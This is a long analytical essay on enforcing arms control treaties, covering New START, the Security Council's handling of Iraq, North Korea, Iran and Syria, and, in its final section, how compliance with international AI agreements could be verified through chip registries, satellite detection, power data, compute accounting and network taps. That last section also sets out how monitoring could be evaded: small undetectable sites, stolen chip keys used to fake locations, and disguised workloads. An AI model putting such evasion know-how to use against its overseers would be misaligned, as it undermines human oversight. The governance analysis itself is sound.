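In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant, Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August Kommersant's source said that the two sides were not talking and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

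Russia and the United States have each blamed the other's priorities. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said that New START had lapsed because Washington was ready to use its spare capacity for nuclear weapons. In November Russia and its military allies still regretted that nobody had put Russia's proposal to keep the treaty's status quo into practice, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

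The talks that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on in November may offer an opening for arms control. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep nuclear cuts before China would negotiate.

It is uncertain whether both sides still keep to 1,550 warheads. Satellites cannot detect extra warheads inside an existing missile, and neither government now has to declare how many warheads it has deployed or open a missile for the other's inspectors.

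### Stakes, resolve and the number of enforcers

Koch and colleagues compared Versailles and Krasnoyarsk with the long disputes over Iraq's and North Korea's weapons and concluded that differences in stakes and resolve may matter most. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about breaking the rules than the enforcers did about upholding them. Germany wanted to be a great power again, while Britain and France were tired of the issue by 1927. The two sides in the Krasnoyarsk dispute were equally determined at first, but the Americans held out longer.

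They also found that governments are more likely to break agreements forced on them, and that a threat of military action was often the most effective inducement. Such a threat is of little use between nuclear powers, because it may be too dangerous to carry out and therefore not credible.

The study's last main finding is that bilateral agreements are easier to enforce. Krasnoyarsk was the study's only purely bilateral case and the only one that ended in compliance without a war. America's allies doubted that the radar mattered much, and the study argues that they would have wavered if they had been parties to the treaty. That is plausible, and Versailles shows that disagreement between even two enforcers can prevent enforcement. But INF and New START were also bilateral, and Washington failed to restore compliance with either. Having a single enforcer removes the need to persuade partners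 but doesn't make the violator more likely to comply.

All four cases that Koch and colleagues studied are violations, so they can't show how often deterrence succeeds. Koch and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. However, a treaty that has been violated once may still have prevented many other violations. The cases are good evidence of how governments behave once deterrence has failed, but they cannot support the study's broader conclusion that deterring a determined violator is perhaps nearly impossible.

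### Cheating and the next agreement

Koch and colleagues cite the strategist Colin Gray's "arms control paradox", in which the rivalry that makes states need an agreement also prevents them from getting one. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, are more hopeful. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated both the INF Treaty and START while Soviet violations of earlier agreements remained unresolved, including the Krasnoyarsk radar and the encryption of missile test data.

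INF is the stronger example. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past commitments an "essential prerequisite" for new agreements, and nine months later he signed the treaty while the radar was still standing. Signing weakened his threat but got rid of an entire class of missiles. If he had insisted that the radar come down first, the missiles might have stayed in Europe for years longer.

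The record on START is more mixed. In August 1988 American negotiators said they could not conclude the treaty while the radar existed. By 1990 they had relaxed this condition, but only after Moscow had admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Demolition was under way when the two presidents signed START in 1991. Continuing the talks may even have helped enforcement, because without them Washington would have had no treaty to withhold from Gorbachev, who wanted one.

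Egel and Vaynman add that violations need not spread. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many other states to use chemical weapons, and North Korea's departure from the NPT did not set off a rush to build nuclear weapons. Most of those other states had their own reasons for restraint, so these examples are weaker evidence of how two rivals would respond to each other's violations. New START, a treaty between two rivals, is less reassuring. The United States extended it for five years in 2021 despite the INF dispute, but Russia suspended its participation two years later.

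### Withdrawal and smaller penalties

For most of these treaties, the ultimate penalty for a violation was withdrawal. Egel and Vaynman object that withdrawal destroys the whole agreement, so a state that later wants the limits back has to negotiate and ratify them again. A state can also use this penalty only once. A rival can therefore commit a series of small violations, each too minor to justify withdrawal.

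A state that withdraws from a treaty also loses its monitoring, just when it has most reason to watch its rival. The loss was small with the INF Treaty, whose inspections had stopped in 2001, but larger with the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration left Open Skies in 2020, citing Russian violations. Egel and Vaynman argue that the flights had been critical in dealing with Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and that Washington could share information from the flights without exposing its own intelligence sources.

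Governments have tried several smaller penalties.

| Response | Example | Effect on monitoring | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the same data or access | United States, New START, 2023 | Both sides learn less | Resume the exchange |
| Hold up another agreement | United States, START, 1988 | None | Sign once the violator complies |
| Build weapons the treaty allows | United States, sea-launched missile, planned 2018 | None | Cancel the programme |
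| Impose sanctions that end on compliance | UN sanctions on Iran | None directly, though the violator may expel inspectors | Lift the sanctions |
| Withdraw | United States, INF, 2019 | Ends the treaty's monitoring | Negotiate a new treaty |

A smaller penalty must still take away something the violator wants. Withholding missile data did not persuade Russia to comply in 2023, but delaying START probably did put pressure on Gorbachev. The violator must also believe that complying will end the penalty, or it will have no more reason to return to the treaty than to leave it.

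The injured state also needs the means to respond in time. A plan to build a new missile takes years to have an effect, so it suits a slow violation such as an unfinished radar. The state would need to have weapons or trade measures ready beforehand to respond to a faster one.

Egel and Vaynman would write the steps for responding to a violation into the agreement, so that governments would not have to argue over each response. Koch and colleagues want the United States to work out which violations are likely, and how it would respond, before it signs anything. The illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk supports their view. When the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, such a violation seemed very unlikely because the Soviet Union could not have hidden it. Governments may be reluctant to admit that they are preparing for a partner to cheat, but Koch and colleagues think a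 potential violator needs to be told.

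## What the UN Security Council did about violations

A treaty partner can punish a violator only with its own resources, but the UN Security Council can order every state to stop trading with the violator and can authorise the use of force. The Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran over their weapons programmes.

### From an inspector's report to a Council vote

Under the IAEA's statute, if the Board of Governors finds from inspectors' evidence that a state is non-compliant, it calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board itself can do little more than withdraw technical help or suspend the state's membership rights.

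The IAEA's statute sets no deadline for reporting non-compliance to the Security Council, so the agency's Board of Governors can hold back a report while diplomats negotiate. The board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 but did not report it to the Council until February 2006. After finding Iran non-compliant again in June 2025, the board waited 15 months to report it.

The Council has 15 members. A decision to impose sanctions or allow force needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain. Members must agree that there is a threat to peace, but they need not find that a state has broken a treaty. The Council has no soldiers or customs officers of its own, so governments have to carry out its orders. Roberts described the Council as the "court of last resort" for withdrawals and non-compliance, but any of the five states with a veto can block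 action against an ally.

A single permanent member can use its veto to block new sanctions on a violator or to prevent the lifting of sanctions that have no end date. Iraq was under open-ended sanctions throughout the 1990s, while North Korea faced no UN sanctions for 13 years after the Board's first finding against it.

### Iraq disarms but cannot prove it

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 km. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would find and destroy the weapons, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear programme. The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, and it promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed.

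Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid the rest. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September Iraqi troops kept another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. In both cases the Council backed the inspectors and Iraq gave way.

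Inspectors took longer to uncover Iraq's biological weapons. They worked out that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then hurriedly admitted that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

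UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many other weapons in the summer of 1991 to conceal how much it had possessed. Because no inspectors had been present and few records existed, Iraq later had no good way to show that these weapons were gone.

Iraq also had less and less reason to comply. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. A 1998 American law made it US policy to support removing Saddam Hussein from power. Since the United States could veto any resolution lifting the sanctions, Iraq could disarm completely and still remain under them.

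Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In December 1998 the inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Several weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which some of the bombs had hit. Iraq did not let inspectors back for four years. This is the danger that Coe and Vaynman's model describes, in which monitoring helps the other side attack.

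In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In November the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance to comply, and UNSCOM's successor carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. Its inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. They did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and began destroying them. The IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

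These results did little to change minds in Washington. A government that was 90 per cent sure Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought inspectors had an even chance of finding them, should still have been 82 per cent sure after a search that found nothing. That calculation is correct, but the initial confidence rested on old evidence, unreliable defectors and Iraq's history of lying. The United States and Britain failed to win a second resolution and invaded in March 2003 without one.

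The Iraq Survey Group, which the US-led coalition sent to look for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991. It also thought that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and had wanted Iran to keep believing he might be armed.

Central enforcement therefore did disarm a determined violator, though it needed unusual advantages, including the defeat of the violator's army, an embargo already in place and inspectors who could demand access to any site. Roberts adds that the existing arms control treaties were essential in creating the will to impose such harsh terms. But the Council never settled what evidence of compliance would be enough, and it could not stop two of its permanent members from acting on their own judgment.

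### North Korea gets there first

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have hidden enough for a bomb. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT.

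The Board found North Korea non-compliant on 1 April, within three weeks of the announcement. In May the Council passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider, but it contained no penalties, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. But a year later it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past production.

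The United States then prepared a sanctions resolution and considered bombing Yongbyon. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the two governments reached the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA supervision. In return, a US-led group of countries would build it two reactors less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime.

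Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in bringing this about. The Council had imposed none, so much of the pressure must have come from the threat of them, along with restrictions the United States had kept since the Korean War and the possibility of an air strike.

The freeze held for eight years, but neither side fully kept its commitments. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the promised reactors until August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Council in February, but the Council took no action.

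The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. By then, sanctions could no longer prevent it from getting a bomb. The permanent members repeatedly agreed to tighten the sanctions until 2017, when they banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea tested five more nuclear weapons over those 11 years.

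Agreement among the great powers also broke down later. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and in March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing sanctions (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

### A deal that turned the veto round

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. After the IAEA Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to suspend certain nuclear work and cooperate with the agency. When Iran refused, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran kept building and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. By then the United States and Europe had added much heavier restrictions on Iran's banks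 and oil sales.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kg of it in gaseous form. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. American officials had calculated that Iran was two or three months away from producing enough material for one bomb. The limits raised this to about a year, which gave other governments time to notice if Iran began producing that material and decide what to do.

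Inspectors also gained more access. They could track Iran's uranium from the mine onwards for 25 years and monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20. Iran would apply the Additional Protocol. If it objected to a visit to an undeclared site, a commission of the parties could order it to admit the inspectors, and the dispute could last no more than 24 days. The order needed only five of the commission's eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit.

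The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as "snapback". Any party could tell the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. Unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, all the old UN sanctions would return automatically. A veto can normally block sanctions, but here Britain, France or the United States could veto the resolution to bring them back, whatever Russia and China wanted. The right to use snapback would expire in October 2025.

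The lifting of sanctions began in January 2016. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the nuclear limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water, a material some reactors use. On 8 May 2018 President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. These were objections to the deal's terms, which Iran had largely kept.

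Iran waited a year after the United States left the nuclear agreement before it began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, a penalty it had designed to survive a Russian veto. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, most of them because the United States had lost the standing to use snapback by leaving the agreement.

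### Strikes, sanctions and lost access

The Board next found against Iran on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), it did so because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspected that the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003.

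Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Israel must have planned its strikes long before the Board voted, so the finding did not cause them. But other governments may still worry that a finding against them will help justify an attack. The Council had not authorised force, and Dunworth points out that even a treaty's enforcement provisions have to comply with the general rules against using force.

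The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants and ended inspections there. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement after UN sanctions returned.

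Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. Only four members of the Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they came back on 27 September. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals, among other measures.

Snapback restored the sanctions but not all the means of applying them. The old resolutions provided for a panel of experts to report on states that broke the sanctions. The UN secretary-general proposed members, but none was approved, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia told the Council the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired on 18 October 2025, leaving no legal basis even for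 the meeting. France is considering other ways to make sure states apply the sanctions. The Associated Press mentions one possibility, a monitoring team run by willing states, like the one that replaced the panel on North Korea.

War resumed on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By June the United States and Iran had signed a preliminary deal to end the fighting. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that any Iranian pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)). The talks stalled, and by early September the two sides were attacking each other again.

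On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. The next day, Russia and China were opposing an attempt to revive the Council's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that when Grossi appealed to the Council for access on 27 October, observers considered the referral largely symbolic because of the veto.

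The main worry is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors should normally check every month. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had lost track of it for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA also does not know exactly where at Isfahan Iran has put a new enrichment plant, which it announced just before the 2025 attack. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

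UN nuclear inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power reactor in Iran since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Arms Control Association refers more generally to periodic access to undamaged sites, but both organizations report that inspectors have not seen the bombed ones.

Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Iran's envoy argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

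This is a reasonable explanation for refusing access to the bombed sites, since an inspector's report on what survived could help someone choose the next targets. But it doesn't excuse the earlier failure to explain the uranium traces, because the Board made its finding about those before the bombing began. The four Western governments also say that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit.

Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November 2026. Its government said it had not suspended its commitments (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026). But the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity" (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee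 said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave (Парламентская газета, *Fars*, 2026). Iran would have to give three months' notice, after which inspectors would lose their legal right to return.

### Syria's chemical weapons

After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its stocks. The Council unanimously ordered Syria to comply and said it would impose penalties if Syria did not. By June 2014 Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

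Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons program, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. When investigators working for the Council and the OPCW blamed the government, Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. The American threat of force and Russian pressure had led Syria to give up a large arsenal, but the Council's threat of penalties achieved little once Russia was no longer willing to carry it out.

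Russia and China also opposed action over Syria's suspected nuclear reactor. The IAEA Board reported the case to the Council in June 2011, but the Council took no action.

### Did the Council do better than treaty partners?

| Case | Finding | Response by the Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections, with sanctions already in force | Iraq disarmed, but the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 |
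| North Korea, plutonium | 1993 | A request to reconsider; no sanctions until 2006 | An eight-year freeze under a separate deal, then a bomb |
| Iran, secret enrichment | 2005 | Sanctions from December 2006 | Limits from 2016, which broke down after 2018 |
| Iran, uranium traces | June 2025 | Old sanctions restored in September 2025 | No access to the bombed sites by late 2026 |
| Syria, chemical attacks | 2016 | Vetoes | Further attacks |

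The Council was sometimes slower than governments acting alone. The United States took almost three and a half years to penalise Russia publicly for its 9M729 missile, while the Council took 13 years to impose its first sanctions on North Korea. The Council acted fastest on Iraq in 1991, when the penalties were already in force, and on Iran in 2025, when they would return without a new vote.

Like the treaty partners, the Council got results when the violator wanted something and believed it could get it by complying. Gorbachev gave up the radar near Krasnoyarsk because he wanted a new treaty, and Iran accepted the 2015 limits because it wanted to sell its oil. But the Council can put far more at stake, because a violator cannot legally avoid the sanctions it orders by trading with countries that have no dispute with the violator.

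Agreement among the great powers seems necessary for a strong response from the Security Council, but it does not guarantee that the response will work. Disagreement among them explains the Council's poor record on Syria well, and much of its delay over North Korea. Roberts thought in 2001 that the future of enforcement depended on whether the major powers cared enough about arms control to cooperate on the hard cases. Yet all five permanent members supported the sanctions on North Korea for 11 years, and it built a nuclear arsenal anyway. They also agreed on the 2015 deal with Iran, but the United States, which had pressed hardest for enforcement, later broke it.

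The Council's penalties may still have discouraged other governments from cheating. Iran and Iraq lost years of oil income, and North Korea lost most of its legal trade. A government considering a secret bomb can see those losses and may decide against it, which leaves no case to study. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, made a similar argument about American sanctions in 2014. He found that after the United States began threatening sanctions in the 1970s, countries that depended on it stopped starting weapons programmes. It then had to impose sanctions mainly on governments with less to lose.

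That argument is persuasive for states with a lot of foreign trade, though it implies that the United States deserves much of the credit. South Korea dropped its weapons plans in the 1970s, without the Council's help, because the United States, its main ally, threatened to abandon it. American and European restrictions also caused most of the economic damage to Iran before 2015, though the Council's resolutions helped by giving other governments a legal reason to join in. Most NPT members have never wanted nuclear weapons, so they should not all be counted as successes for deterrence.

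### When the enforcer breaks the bargain

A penalty deters cheating only if compliance brings something better. In the repeated game described earlier, an 11 per cent chance of punishment was enough to restrain a patient rival. Suppose that in any year there is also a probability f that Borland will punish Arden permanently even though Arden has complied. Arden is then in the same position as a state that faces false alarms, and with the same points the chance of punishment for cheating must be at least

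2f + 0.11.

If Arden thinks there is a 25 per cent chance each year that Borland will abandon the deal, a 61 per cent chance of punishment is needed to deter Arden from cheating. If Arden puts the chance of Borland leaving above about 44 per cent, even certain punishment will not deter it. Better inspectors cannot solve this problem, because they can only show that Arden is complying, which Borland already knows.

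Iran had complied for more than two years when the United States restored sanctions in 2018. Iraq had destroyed its weapons stocks more than a decade before the 2003 invasion. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. North Korea kept its programme and has not been invaded, and its officials have cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. The comparison is partly self-serving, since North Korea could already destroy much of Seoul with artillery. Still, a government deciding whether to trust an offer of sanctions relief has little evidence that complying would protect it.

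The 2015 deal made this weakness worse. Snapback protected the other parties if Iran cheated and had an ally on the Council, but no similar procedure protected Iran if the United States left. Iran's only real response was to stop observing the nuclear limits, as it had warned in the agreement that it might. It began doing so in 2019, and in 2025 Britain, France and Germany cited those breaches when they brought back the UN sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2026 that his country was willing to accept verification again, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

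## What could be observed of AI development

Inspectors are shut out of Iran's bombed nuclear plants, but they know what they would measure there, because nuclear safeguards rely on measuring kilograms of uranium and plutonium. For AI, governments would first have to agree on what to measure.

Governments could limit how much computation developers use in training, the stage at which a model learns from data. They could limit capabilities, for instance by banning any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. They could also restrict deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to test how much a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Governments could also restrict certain kinds of research. *An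 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit both training and dangerous research.

Most proposals, whatever they limit, would have monitors observe chips and the data centres that house them. Computing capacity, or compute, is much harder to copy than a trained model, which is a file, or a better training method, which one person can explain to another in conversation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, and that governments can deny others access to advanced chips. Compute is also measurable, usually in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Rules on frontier models typically start at around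 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

### Tracking new chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the monitoring of compute into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and checking how owners use the declared ones. A regime needs all three. Perfect records from every declared data centre would reveal nothing about a secret one, just as the fuel accounts at Tuwaitha revealed nothing about Iraq's bomb programme next door.

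New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could record each AI chip as it leaves the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and enter its destination in a registry. Inspectors would then count the chips at the data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removes any.

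Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin such inspections immediately if they allowed one another access. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

A chip could also help prove its location. Servers around the world would send it messages and time its replies. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need more secure chips.

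Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips can be tracked today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that make them. They did not assess the legal and commercial obstacles, which look formidable. The United States and China could not run a chip registry without help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Ansari warns that chip production may not stay so concentrated.

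### Finding undeclared chips

Epoch AI, a research group, has searched permits, company documents and satellite images for the world's largest AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

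Inspectors could find more than the 15 per cent, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, and under an agreement most owners would declare their chips. But the gap between the two figures matters, because a company's name on a sales record does not show an inspector which building to visit.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images identified every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

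Smaller sites also resemble a larger number of innocent buildings. By an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If Borland's analysts wrongly flagged one ordinary data centre in twenty, they would raise 50 false alarms among 1,000 large sites and 1,500 among 30,000 small ones, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

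This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. The other two tasks begin with chips that monitors already know about. A lower limit makes those tasks more expensive because more owners fall under the rules, but it doesn't make registered chips harder to find.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but concealment would make detection less likely at every size.

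Tracking chips early would help with this problem. Once a registry covers every new chip, the hidden stock can no longer grow, and Borland has to search only for chips that Arden acquired before then. Each year without a registry increases the number of those chips.

### Checking how owners use declared chips

Inspectors can count a missile's warheads by opening it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that without special tools they can learn almost nothing about the work a computer is doing, even when standing next to it.

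Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to observe AI development. Security features inside the chips could keep a record of what they run, network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Each could eventually provide useful evidence by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical methods for now.

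Power data can show roughly how much computing a site does, but not what it is for, because a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run. Software that combines power use with other measurements has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Ansari cautions that those tests took place in cooperative settings, and that nobody has systematically tried the software on operators who disguise their work.

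Monitors may not need to recognise every job. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs everything its chips do and shows that too few hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, and Arden has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A forbidden run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 20,000 chips supplies 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, so Borland would have to confirm how Arden used about 84 per cent of them to rule out a forbidden run there.

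Borland would have to confirm more than 98 per cent with a limit of 10²⁴, but none with a limit of 10²⁶, because the whole site could not finish a run above the higher limit in that time. This qualifies Koopmanschap and Barten's view that monitoring known chips remains effective as the limit falls. They can assume so because governments could always shut down a doubtful facility, but a government that wants to keep its data centres working would need almost complete accounts at the lower limit.

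To confirm an entry in Arden's log, Borland could rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. It would need Arden's code and data, which Arden would hand over only to a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Rerunning the same AI computation can also give slightly different results, so the two sides would have to agree on how large a difference is suspicious.

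*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a network tap that would let the operator keep its data. The device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passes. The fingerprint changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Borland receives the fingerprints and Arden stores the data. Later, Borland can pick fingerprints at random, and Arden must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to Borland. If Arden had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

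Both sides do not have to trust any single processor in this design, so nobody has to prove that a chip has no hidden flaws. The device is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. The tap is meant to prevent Arden from sending out the results of a secret training run unnoticed, though it could not stop the run itself. It works only if monitors also watch the building for other ways to get the results out.

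### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registries and inspections | Usable now, if states allow access | Miss undeclared chips |
| Satellite images | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Miss smaller sites |
| Power data | Usable now for rough estimates | Cannot identify the type of work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Need little preparation | Depend on how many people know, and whether they talk |
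| Location reports from chips | Need more secure chips | A stolen key allows false reports |
| Network taps | Designs exist; analysis of the data needs research | Depend on physical monitoring of the site |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Honest results can differ |
| Counting operations inside the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | No working prototype |

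Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari suggests that monitoring hardware should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, since no device can resist every attack by a state. Some of the same hardware could also help enforce a treaty by blocking forbidden work.

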